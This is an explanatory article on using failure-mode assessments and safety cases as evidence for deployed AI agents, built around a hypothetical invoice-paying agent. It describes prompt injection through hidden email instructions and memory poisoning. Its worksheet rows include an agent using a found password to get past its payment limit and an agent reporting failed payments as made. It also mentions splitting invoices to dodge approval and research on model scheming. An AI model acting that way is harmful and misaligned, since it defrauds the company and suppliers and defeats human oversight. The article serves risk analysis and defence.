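# Failure-mode assessments as safety evidence for deployed AI agents

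## Failure modes, AI agents and safety cases

A failure-mode assessment is a written analysis that lists the ways a system can fail, along with the causes, effects and likelihood of each and the measures that prevent or catch it. Engineers have long made such assessments for aircraft, ships, cars and hospital procedures. Their standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team works through a system by part or function and fills in a table, called the worksheet, with a row for each way of failing. Companies that build AI agents have begun to catalogue failures in a similar way, and a company may give the result to a regulator, an auditor or a customer as evidence that its agent is safe. But engineers devised the method mainly to improve designs, and an assessment that helps improve a design can still be poor evidence of safety.

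### The system under assessment

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. It consists of an AI model and its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. In an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices, the model is the trained program that interprets each invoice and chooses the next step. The instructions describe the job, and the tools are the software the agent can operate. The memory carries information from one step or one week to the next, and the permissions determine how much the agent can do without a person's approval.

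Each part of a deployed system can change the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the model misreads one digit of a bank account number. If it only answers questions in a chat window, it produces a wrong line of text, which a clerk may or may not notice. If it can operate the payment system, it sends money to a stranger's account. The model is the same in both cases, so even a careful assessment of the model alone leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to know. The assessment should cover the whole deployed system, including the people who approve its actions.

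In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failure modes, based on its own red teaming (testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail). Teams across the company vetted the taxonomy, and Microsoft then interviewed outside developers. Some of the failures, such as bias and invented facts, are familiar from earlier AI systems but matter more once a system acts on them. Others, such as failures in the messages between agents, are specific to agents. In Microsoft's worked example, an attacker plants a malicious instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent later recalls it, acts on it and leaks private data. Microsoft suggests requiring outside validation before anything enters the memory, limiting which components can access it, and controlling the format of its contents, all of which are changes to the system around the model.

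Microsoft also separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. The memory attack shows why an assessor of agents needs to consider both, because it starts as a security breach and could end up harming a customer. The taxonomy draws heavily on one company's products, and Microsoft calls it a first iteration, so it is probably more useful for suggesting failures to check for than as a complete list.

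### From cause to residual risk

Several terms used in failure analysis are easy to confuse. Suppose a fraudster emails a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks, and the invoice agent believes it and pays the next bill into the fraudster's account. The *cause* is that the agent cannot check where the notice came from. The *failure mode*, the specific way the system fails to do what it should, is that the agent pays a genuine invoice to the wrong account. The *effect* is that the money is gone and the supplier is still unpaid, while the books show the bill as settled. The *hazard*, or potential source of harm, is an agent that can move money on the strength of messages from outsiders, and it exists whether or not a fraudster ever writes. The *harm* is the loss that the company or the supplier bears. *Risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Phoning the supplier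 before any change of account would be a *safeguard* (called a risk control in standards), a measure that prevents a failure, catches it or limits its harm. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place, for example because somebody skips the call or dials the number on the forged notice.

Definitions of a failure mode vary. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines it as the manner in which an observer sees the failure, usually with its impact on the equipment. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), which engineers usually cite as IEC 60812, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs" and notes that the lost function may identify the mode. The second definition is easier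 to apply to agents because an assessor can name the function that the agent did not perform, even though a model has no mechanical parts.

Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on the level of the system the team is analyzing. The Department of Defense distinguished the effect of a failure on the item itself, on the next level up, and on the whole system. The misread digit is thus a failure mode of the model and, one level higher, a cause of the agent's wrong payment. A team that does not choose a level before it starts will tend to list the same event twice under different names. The department also used the term "undetectable failure" for a failure mode that gives the operator no sign that anything is wrong. Agents seem especially prone to these, since a payment to the wrong account can look exactly like a correct one in the log. The same document defines severity by the worst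 consequence that could follow, not the usual one. Many worksheets multiply a severity score by scores for occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number (RPN).

Harm can occur without a failure. The invoice agent could pay every bill correctly on the day it arrives and so empty the account the company uses to pay its staff. An FMEA that examines how each part might fail can miss such a case. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions and interactions as well as failed parts.

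Researchers disagree about which harms an assessment should cover. Much of the AI safety literature concerns catastrophes, and one influential definition of catastrophe starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which an agent that processes invoices is unlikely to cause. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call this focus inconsistent, because an AI system with a wrongly specified goal is a known hazard however many people it could kill. In their field, safety engineering, developers first eliminate a hazard if possible, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. The paper's AI example is work by OpenAI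 and the research group Apollo on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. A training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and a developer that goes ahead accepts the rest as residual risk.

### What a safety case is

A worksheet of failure modes and safeguards gives reason to believe a system is safe only if someone explains why the list is complete enough and the safeguards good enough. In many dangerous industries, that explanation takes the form of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to give sound, clear and convincing reasons to believe that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes this definition as its starting point.

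A safety case therefore has three parts. The *claim* is what is supposed to be true, here that this agent, with these tools and payment limits, is safe enough to pay this company's invoices. The *evidence* is what anyone can inspect, such as the failure-mode assessment, test results and logs. The *argument* explains why this kind and amount of evidence is enough for the claim, and it can follow one of several standard patterns. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts scope as a fourth part, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. In its sketch for a widely available model, the scope covers the training process, who has access, the monitoring, and an allowance for later improvements. Once improvements use up the allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gains a new tool.

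Buhl and colleagues insist that the claim be about an outcome. "The team tested the system with the best available techniques" and "the team carried out an FMEA" both describe a process, and either could be true of an unsafe agent. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective is a chance of no more than one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. They presume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so whoever wants to deploy it must show that it is safe. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. For example, the company may have swapped in a new model after the tests.

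Safety engineers and AI researchers differ over when the work on a safety case should happen. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI mostly justify a finished system at release, on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many. They want the case to begin with the design and last until the system is retired. This seems right for a company that trains its own model. A company that rents a model cannot change how it was trained, so the design decisions that count are about instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A failure-mode assessment made while those are still open records those decisions.

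It is less clear how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance.

### Two histories

The better-supported date for the start of formal FMEA is the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry needed it, according to SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001). Training courses often trace it to a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949, but Jimmy123, in *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, asks who has ever seen the document. SAE, the American engineering society, published its own procedure in 1967, and a US military standard for ships followed in 1974. The 1980 revision served the whole Department of Defense but expressly excluded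 software. According to its foreword, the method's greatest fault was that it had done little to improve designs, because teams did the analysis too late and in isolation. Ford adapted FMEA to cars and factories in 1988. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the department to rely more on commercial practice. The military standard was among those marked for cancellation, and SAE wrote a successor that covered software. Internationally, IEC first published on FMEA in 1985. The third edition of its standard, IEC 60812 (2018), applies to hardware, software, processes and human action in any combination. IEC says an FMEA may support certification or a safety analysis for regulators, but that its standard is generic and gives no specific guidance on safety.

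Safety cases began as a regulatory requirement. Britain formally introduced them for the nuclear industry in 1965, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires every site licensed under that year's Nuclear Installations Act to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, connects their adoption to disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, after which offshore operators had to produce them. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment. Their use for the most capable AI models dates from 2024, when AISI began a research programme on them and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full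 safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and set out to produce partial sketches. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, also took up safety cases.

### Who reads the documents

Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought a safety case should first assure the operator that its own approach to safety has been systematic, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Buhl and colleagues propose that at AI developers, one team should write the case, a separate internal team should review it, and the leadership should decide. An *internal auditor* has the narrower job of checking, for the management or board, whether staff followed the company's own rules and whether the safeguards on paper exist in practice.

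A *regulator* can act on what it reads. According to Sujan and colleagues, national regulators can typically issue warnings and withhold or withdraw permission to operate. ONR inspectors judge nuclear safety cases against a published set of principles. Regulators, like companies, can lack experience with the method, which Sujan and colleagues count among the threats to it. In EU law, the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, has different duties from the *deployer*, which uses it.

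A *certification body* checks a system or an organisation against a standard. IEC writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. Where the law sets the requirements, the provider or an outside body carries out a *conformity assessment* to establish that the system meets them. The evidence for this assessment includes the *risk management file*, the provider's records of how it identified, judged, reduced and monitored risks.

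An *outside evaluator* examines the system as well as the paperwork, often by attacking the system. AISI points out that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence that the safeguard works only if the team was capable and had good reason to try.

The *customer* mostly wants to know whether its own use falls inside the scope of the claim. A powerful customer can demand the whole case, as the Ministry of Defence does for the equipment it buys. Companies usually keep safety cases confidential, so a small firm that subscribes to an invoice agent may have to settle for a certificate or a summary.

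### Kinds of evidence

These readers can draw on several kinds of evidence. Written analysis (the worksheet or an STPA study) records which failures a team foresaw and what it put in place against each. Theory and controlled studies address how much such analyses can miss and whether two teams would produce the same one. Tests, including red teaming, measure how an agent behaves under conditions the testers chose. Records of deployed agents, which a provider gathers through *post-market monitoring* (the planned collection and review of data on a system after its release), show what happens in actual use. Accident inquiries reconstruct what an assessment left out and who had relied on it.

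## How a failure-mode assessment of an agent is made

A team assesses an agent in the same steps it would use for a brake pedal. It decides what the analysis covers, lists what the system should do and asks how each function can fail. For each failure, it traces the effects and causes, scores the risk, adds safeguards and scores the risk again. It gives every unfinished task an owner and a date. The car industry has a particularly detailed version of this procedure. Its American and German trade associations, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the VDA, used to publish separate manuals, so a supplier with customers in both countries often had to do the work twice. In 2019 the associations issued a joint handbook with seven steps, which VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the VDA's quality centre, lists as preparation, structure analysis, function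 analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation.

Suppose a company's invoice agent reads supplier emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and pays invoices of up to €5,000 without a person's approval. It processes 10,000 invoices a month. The scores below are also imaginary.

### Boundary and functions

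The team first draws a boundary around what it will analyse. Here the boundary should include the model, its instructions and memory, the mailbox, the purchase-order database, the payment system and the clerk who approves invoices above €5,000. The bank and the suppliers' computers are outside it because the company cannot change them. But thousands of supplier emails cross the boundary each month, and the team has to treat them as inputs that may be wrong or hostile.

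The team also records the exact version of each part. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results support claims only about the configuration that was tested. If the company changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

Team members should come from different departments and consult specialists where they lack knowledge, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). The team for the invoice agent should include at least someone from accounts, the engineer who connected the tools and a security specialist. The engineer may not know that suppliers often attach a second copy of an invoice to a reminder, which could lead the agent to pay twice. The team can start from a generic worksheet for similar systems, or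 from a published list such as Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, but it should set its own scores.

The team next lists the agent's functions. William Levinson, in the trade magazine Quality Digest (2020), passes on the handbook's advice to phrase each one as a verb with an object: read the email, match the invoice, pay the supplier, record the result. The team also lists limits, such as "ask for approval above €5,000" and "use only its own credentials", which are easy to forget because nothing visible happens when an agent respects them. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when an agent passes a case to a person because its information is incomplete. Without that rule, every invoice the agent holds for a clerk looks like a failure, which gives the team a reason to make the agent guess.

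### Failure modes, effects and causes

Many teams use guide words, such as "missing", "incorrect" or "too little", to think of ways a function can fail. For the function "pay the supplier", a team might list no payment, a payment of the wrong amount, a payment to the wrong account and a payment made twice. Teams using this method consider one function at a time, whereas STPA also covers how the parts interact.

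Levinson's article fills in the effect, mode and cause by negating a function at each of three levels. Negating the purpose of the whole process, which is to pay suppliers what the company owes them, gives the effect. Negating one step, such as sending money to the supplier's account, gives the failure mode. Negating what a part does within that step gives the cause. In this example, the model treats the text of an email as a command when it should treat it as information. The team starts from the failure mode, then asks what follows from it and why it might happen.

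The four rows below come from such a worksheet. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection, each scored from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The last column gives the RPN.

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pays to altered bank details | Follows an instruction hidden in an email | A criminal has the money and the supplier is unpaid | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
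| B | Pays an invoice twice | Treats a copy attached to a reminder as a new invoice | The company is out of pocket until the supplier refunds it | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| C | Reports a failed payment as made | Misreads an unclear error message from the payment system | The supplier is unpaid and the books show the bill as settled | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| D | Uses credentials that nobody gave it | Finds a password in an old email and uses it to get past a block | The agent can act beyond its €5,000 limit | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

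### Choosing the scores

Severity scales from manufacturing do not fit this agent well. In Mississippi State University's process FMEA handout, *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a score of 1 means the customer will probably not notice the failure, 4 to 6 means some dissatisfaction, and 7 or 8 means the product does not work. Carmakers generally keep 9 and 10 for danger to people and breaches of the law. A misdirected payment is unlikely to injure anyone, so the company has to write its own scale before it scores anything.

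*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by the scope of the possible harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had at the time, and whether someone could detect the failure before harm occurred. The paper's ratings are judgments that it has not validated. A team that scores detection in its own column will count it twice unless it drops the last criterion. *Recursive Governance* (2026) instead weights an agent's tools, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. That works for the payment system, but it would give a low weight to the mailbox, where the failure in row A begins.

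The invoice team scores the worst plausible outcome. It gives row A a 9 because the money is hard to recover and, if the altered details stay in the agent's memory, every later payment meant for that supplier would go to the same criminal. Row D gets a 10 because somebody else's password may let the agent get around the €5,000 limit on what it can lose through its own permissions. A double payment is less serious because most suppliers will return the money.

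iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* reproduces an older AIAG scale that gives a failure rate for each occurrence score. A score of 6 means 1 in 80, which for this agent is 125 double payments a month. A score of 4 means 1 in 2,000, or five failed payments a month that the agent reports as made. Row A's score of 3 means 1 in 15,000, or about eight payments a year to altered bank details. Row D's score of 2 means 1 in 150,000, or one event every 15 months.

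A July 2026 Quality Digest article on AI in medical care recommends taking these rates from validation data, so that 94% accuracy becomes a failure rate of about 6%. For the invoice agent, that would be 600 invoices a month, but this figure combines all the failure modes, and most of the 600 errors might be harmless. It also can't be used to estimate the rate for row A, which depends on how many criminals try and how skilled they are. A short trial can't establish the rate for row D either. Even if the true rate were ten times higher than the team believes, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no cases in a month of 10,000 invoices.

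A detection score measures how likely the safeguards are to catch a failure, and 10 means they almost certainly will not. In the 2019 handbook, the score depends on the kind of safeguard. According to Levinson, human inspection cannot score better than 6 in the handbook's table for processes. Row C, where a clerk compares the agent's reports with the bank statement, gets that score. Row B gets a 3 because the accounting software flags repeated invoice numbers. In row A, the company learns of the fraud only when the supplier complains.

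The timing of detection matters more for an agent that moves money than for a factory, which can usually recall a faulty part. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, gives financial transfers as an example of an irreversible outcome and recommends reliable real-time controls for such outcomes. The team should therefore score only detection that happens before the money is transferred.

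### Safeguards, new scores and owners

The team starts with row A. It has the payment software compare the account on every payment with a separate record of suppliers' bank details, which the agent cannot edit, and hold the payment if the two differ. It then rescores the row as 9×2×3=54. The new safeguard depends on the separate record being correct. If a clerk updates that record from emailed notices, a criminal can send the clerk a false notice.

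Severity stays at 9 because a payment that gets through does as much harm as before. Barsalou notes that better prevention and detection do not change severity, and that lowering it takes a new concept. In his example, a university that feared high renovation costs in new housing cut the severity score from 7 to 3 by switching to interior rooms whose layout it could easily alter. The equivalent here would be a lower payment limit, or an agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release.

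A sceptical reviewer might challenge the new occurrence score. The check stops the payment but does not stop the model from following hidden instructions, so the cause is as frequent as before. If occurrence refers to the cause, it should stay at 3 and the row should score 81, but if it refers to wrong payments, a 2 is defensible. The team should write down which meaning it uses, because otherwise a single safeguard can lower the scores in two columns without anybody noticing.

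Each action needs a responsible person and a due date, and the worksheet should show its status and, once it is finished, the completion date. The responsible person should be able to make the change, so for row A that is probably whoever runs the payment software. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the agent itself as the accountable control, however well its developers have trained it to follow rules. The team should not enter the new score until the check is running and somebody has confirmed that it works. AIAG (2020) states in a correction to the handbook that if a team takes no action, the risk does not change and the priority does not go down.

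The worksheet is still subject to revision after that. Levinson's article treats the words "new", "changed" and "different" as warnings that there may be new failure modes and causes. For the invoice agent, a new model from the supplier or an additional tool would be enough reason to review all four rows again.

### What is wrong with the risk priority number

Before the new check, the RPN ranks the rows in the order A, C, D, B. The company would therefore deal with a wrongly reported payment before an agent that uses other people's passwords, the most severe failure on the sheet. Row D ranks lower because the formula gives the three scores equal weight, so D's low occurrence and detection scores offset its severity.

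This happens often. Barsalou compares a life-threatening failure scored 10, 6 and 2 with one that customers would hardly notice, scored 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120. Carmakers knew about the problem. According to Levinson, their older practice required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. Under that rule, row D would get attention.

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) raises a more basic objection to multiplying the scores, which is that they are ranks. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding numbers makes sense only if the steps between them are equal, and multiplying them also requires a true zero. Fahrenheit has no true zero, so 80°F is not a third hotter than 60°F. The steps on the occurrence scale are also unequal. When the team lowers row A from 3 to 2, it claims a tenfold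 drop in frequency. Lowering row B from 6 to 4 would be a 25-fold drop, but both changes reduce the RPN by a third.

Wheeler also finds that the 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different values, unevenly spread between 1 and 1,000, with as many as 24 combinations sharing a single value. The highest value is 1,000 and the next is 900. Many combinations produce row B's 72, so a failure with severity 9, occurrence 4 and detection 2 would have the same RPN as the double payment. The size of an RPN is also hard to judge, since 360 may sound modest but is higher than the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 combinations.

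Another problem, raised in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), is that a better detection score can cut the RPN sharply without reducing the hazard. Suppose the invoice company skipped the bank-details check and instead bought an alarm that reliably reports a payment to a new account an hour after the money has left. A careless team might give the alarm a detection score of 2, and row A's RPN would become 9×3×2=54, the same as for blocking the payment.

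Thresholds make these flaws worse. AWS's *Implementation guidelines*, Amazon's advice on FMEA for software teams, recommends starting with failure modes that have an RPN above 200 and then working down. On the invoice worksheet, that first pass would find nothing, because the highest RPN is row A's 189. With a threshold of 100, which some textbooks recommend, the company would act on rows A and C and leave row D alone. Barsalou advises against thresholds in real assessments, though some customers impose them. A supplier who must get below a threshold has an incentive to lower a score by a point.

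Teams still use the RPN even when they know its defects. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from specialists in particle therapy for cancer, uses an RPN-based analysis and discusses its weaknesses in an appendix. The report adds that averaging different raters' scores is not justified either. If one member of the invoice team gives a failure a 10 and another gives it a 4, the average of 7 hides a disagreement they ought to discuss.

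Wheeler proposes writing the three scores side by side as a code, severity first, and sorting by that. This would put the invoice rows in the order D, A, C, B. A reader of his article objected that on a ten-point scale this puts 811 above 799, so a severe failure that almost never happens outranks a slightly milder one that happens constantly and nobody can detect. The objection seems fair, although the code at least shows all three scores.

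A company that has real figures for rates and losses can do better than either method. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. If row A really occurs eight times a year, each payment is at the €5,000 limit and nobody recovers the money, the company loses €40,000 a year, which it can compare with the cost of the check. But Pan and colleagues add that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an average can mislead. The invoice company has no reliable figure for the rate or the loss in row D.

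### The Action Priority tables

In June 2019 AIAG (2019) announced that the joint handbook would replace the RPN with a method called Action Priority. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but it looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The result is High, Medium or Low, and depends most on severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Barsalou, for a High the team must either improve the safeguards or write down a strong reason why the present ones are enough. For a Medium it should do one or the other, and for a Low it may do nothing.

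Barsalou condenses the several pages of tables into a single grid. The invoice rows compare with the other rankings on that grid as follows.

| Row | S, O, D | Rank by RPN | Rank by severity first | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 7 | 1 (189) | 2 | High |
| B | 4, 6, 3 | 4 (72) | 4 | Medium |
| C | 6, 4, 6 | 2 (144) | 3 | Low |
| D | 10, 2, 4 | 3 (80) | 1 | Low |
| A with the bank-details check | 9, 2, 3 | (54) | | Low |

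Action Priority correctly picks out row A. It ranks row B above row C because it treats severities from 4 to 6 alike and then separates them by occurrence. But it puts the most severe row in the lowest class. When severity is 9 or 10 and occurrence is 2 or 3, a detection score of 4 gives Low, 5 gives Medium and 7 gives High. The company's duty to act on an agent that uses other people's passwords therefore depends on a point or two in a score that it largely guessed. For this reason, the old rule about a severity of 9 or 10 seems worth keeping alongside the new tables.

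The replacement does favor prevention over detection, as Levinson shows with a drill press that makes holes in metal flanges. Workers sometimes put a flange in the wrong position, with only their vigilance to prevent it, so he scores the failure 7 for severity and 8 for both occurrence and detection. The factory then spent about $25 on an electrical contact that stops the drill unless the flange is in place. This lowers the detection score to 2, but the priority stays High because workers misplace flanges as often as before. Only a device that pushes the flange into position lowers the priority to Low.

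The handbook also links occurrence scores to the type of prevention. Measures that rely on people following rules cannot score better than 2, and a 1 means the cause physically cannot produce the failure. By analogy, an instruction that forbids an agent to use other credentials relies on compliance. Removing passwords from every place the agent can read comes closer to a 1.

It is less clear that the new method saves work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more would have required 5,141 actions, and acting only on High priorities would have required 3,199. Acting on both High and Medium priorities would have required about as many actions as the RPN rule, with no statistically significant difference. The simulated scores were spread evenly, which real ones are not, so these counts are a poor guide to any actual worksheet. SAE International's *J1739* (2021),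 another widely used standard, also introduced Action Priority but lets teams choose between it and the RPN.

The handbook defines Action Priority as the urgency of further action, not the level of risk, so a row marked Low in a worksheet received as evidence may still describe a failure that could ruin the company.

### Assessing how the model was trained

A design FMEA examines a product, and a process FMEA examines the steps by which people make it. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies a process FMEA to machine learning. Most of the team work at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, and Seifert works at the testing firm TÜV Rheinland. The paper divides the making of a model into eleven steps, from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deployment, validation and feedback from use. Its template keeps the RPN and lists failure modes, causes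 and good practice for each step, and the team using it adds its own scores, actions and owners.

One step is preprocessing, in which engineers clean the data and convert it into a form the model can use. The template lists "insufficient data preprocessing" as a failure mode. Under the guide word "missing", it gives poor handling of missing values as the cause and a standard cleaning procedure as the remedy. Some other remedies fit their causes less well. For badly chosen input variables, the template recommends recording every change to the data, which would help a team find the mistake later but would hardly prevent it. The main text lists poor handling of missing values as a failure, while the template lists it as a cause, so even specialists can have trouble telling failures from causes.

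Schmitt and colleagues present the method as one part of a safety case and acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate it on a real project. Their examples come mostly from vehicles and their sensors. A company that rents a language model for its invoice agent cannot inspect most of the eleven steps and would have to ask the model's developer about them, but it still carries out the last three itself. According to the template, for example, a test set derived from the development data gives a false sense of reliability. The invoice team would make this mistake if it tested the agent on the same emails it had used to refine the instructions. The template also recommends having a way to return to an earlier version and advises against letting a model keep learning after release, because nobody has validated what it learns. An agent with a memory can change its behaviour in use even if the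 model stays fixed, so the assessment needs separate rows for the memory.

### Rows for tools, memory and approval steps

Pan and colleagues' worksheet for such systems lists twelve failure modes with their typical causes, the signals that reveal them and the controls against them, but no scores. For tool failures, which include row C, the causes include timeouts and changes to the software the agent uses, the signals include a sudden rise in errors, and the controls include a circuit breaker that stops the agent from retrying repeatedly. For unsafe actions, which include row D, the causes include excess permissions, and the signals include an attempt to reach credentials. The controls are minimal permissions, an independent gate that checks each action, human confirmation and a way to undo the action. The invoice team can base a detection score for row D on the signals listed there.

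Poisoned or outdated memory has a separate entry. Remedies include filtering what enters the memory, letting old items expire and rejecting items that contradict verified information. For the invoice agent, the row would read "uses bank details from memory that are no longer correct". The cause could be a criminal planting false details or a supplier changing banks.

Approval steps need rows as well, because they can fail without a fault in the model. Pan and colleagues name unclear escalation paths and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clerk who sees hundreds of correct requests may approve the next one without reading it. The agent could also avoid the approval limit by splitting a €9,000 invoice into two payments of €4,500, neither of which needs approval. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits through gates that are outside the agent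 and that it cannot waive. Here the gate could add up all payments against the same purchase order.

Other adaptations change the scores. For example, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detection score with the breadth of a failure's impact when sorting the faults of an agent that is already running.

### Keeping causes apart from events

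Lists of AI risks often include "prompt injection" (row A), in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026), which covers risk in financial institutions, argues that prompt injection is a cause and that the event to record is the unauthorised payment that results. An event may have several causes, but each incident gets one primary event so that nobody counts the same loss twice. Separating causes from events also divides responsibility, with engineers and security staff owning the causes and the business owning the events.

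This lets safeguards target the failure whatever caused it. The bank-details check in row A works against a hidden instruction, a forged supplier notice or a misread digit, while a filter for hidden instructions works against only the first. In the worksheet, the company can give each cause its own line and occurrence score under the same failure mode, and the check will appear on every line.

Politano does not keep to the separation entirely. One decision rule classes a payment as "unauthorised execution" if an attacker manipulated the agent and as "autonomous policy violation" if the agent exceeded its limits unprompted. The difference between the two is their cause. An invoice company following the rule would have to establish whether an attack had occurred before it could classify the loss, which might take weeks if the payment looks normal in the log.

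Published lists of agent vulnerabilities are useful for filling in the column of causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) labels 451 incidents with codes such as tool misuse and memory poisoning, taken from a list by the security non-profit OWASP. It uses the codes to classify incidents by how they happened, not by how severe they were. A worksheet that borrows the codes should do the same, since memory poisoning could result in an outdated phone number or a year of payments to a criminal.

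## How the assessment supports a claim of safety

A failure-mode assessment supports a claim of safety by elimination. If a team has found every important way a system can cause harm and has dealt with each one, little risk should remain. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, puts this reasoning at the core of a safety case and calls it the risk argument. Developers have to show that they identified all the hazards and sufficiently reduced the risk from each.

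The safety conclusion depends on the list of failures being complete, because a worksheet that covers every listed failure well can still omit one that nobody thought of. A worksheet's length is a poor guide to safety, since a long one could come from a careful team or from a dangerous system. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case includes a risk identification report as evidence, alongside test results and red-team reports. That report covers the risks, the method used to identify them, and any outside check. A worksheet can serve the same purpose for an agent.

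### The argument for the invoice agent

Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins defines the terms of this claim before arguing for it. A design document identifies the pump, the treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins then makes a separate claim for each hazard in the log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

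The top claim for the invoice agent is that it is safe enough to pay this company's supplier invoices. The claim covers the whole agent, in the versions the team recorded, and only for the invoice volume and approval limit the team analysed. "Safe enough" needs a figure, such as the largest yearly loss the company will accept. Somebody outside the project should set that figure before the team scores anything, because otherwise the standard is likely to drift towards whatever the agent achieves.

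The top claim rests on four sub-claims, and the worksheet supports some of them much better than others.

| Sub-claim | What the worksheet contributes | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The team found the important failure modes | The functions the team considered and the failures it listed | A second method such as STPA, red teaming, and records of failures in use that nobody had listed |
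| Each failure mode has a safeguard that works | The name of each safeguard and the cause it addresses | Tests that provoke the failure while the safeguard is running |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Scores before and after the safeguards | Measured rates and losses, and a decision by a named risk owner |
| All this holds for the version now running | The versions the team analysed | A log of changes, new tests after each change, and monitoring |

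The worksheet best supports the claim that the team found the important failure modes, because a reviewer can see which functions the team considered and look for gaps. Even so, it records only what the team thought of. It gives little evidence that the safeguards work, because it mostly records what they are meant to do. Row A records that the payment software compares account numbers, but the company can learn whether this works only by sending the agent a forged notice and checking whether the payment stops. How many such trials it needs is a statistical question. The scores are even weaker evidence about the remaining risk, since they are ranks and cannot be added up to a yearly loss.

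Hawkins also recommends keeping the risk argument separate from what he calls confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust it. "The payment software blocks an unknown account" belongs in the risk argument because it concerns a step on the way to harm, while "A security specialist joined the workshop" belongs in a confidence argument attached to the claim that the team found the important failure modes. Developers who mix the two tend to produce long, rambling documents that make readers lose track of the risks. A reviewer can check for mixing by crossing out every sentence about the team's diligence and seeing whether a risk argument remains.

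### Defeaters

A failure mode is a way the agent can go wrong, whereas a defeater is a way the argument about the agent can go wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety case for a small drone, which includes the requirement that the drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is an "unless" clause: unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

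Some defeaters are rebuttals, which show that a claim is false. Hawkins gives the example of a claim that a certain type of failure cannot happen, when the system's history contains one. Others undercut a claim by casting doubt on its support without showing that it is false. Most defeaters for a new agent will probably undercut, because the company has few records that could contradict its claims.

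The claim that the team found the invoice agent's important failure modes holds unless harm can occur while every function works as it should. For example, the agent could empty the wages account by paying every bill promptly. An STPA study of how the payments interact with the company's other spending would help to answer this defeater.

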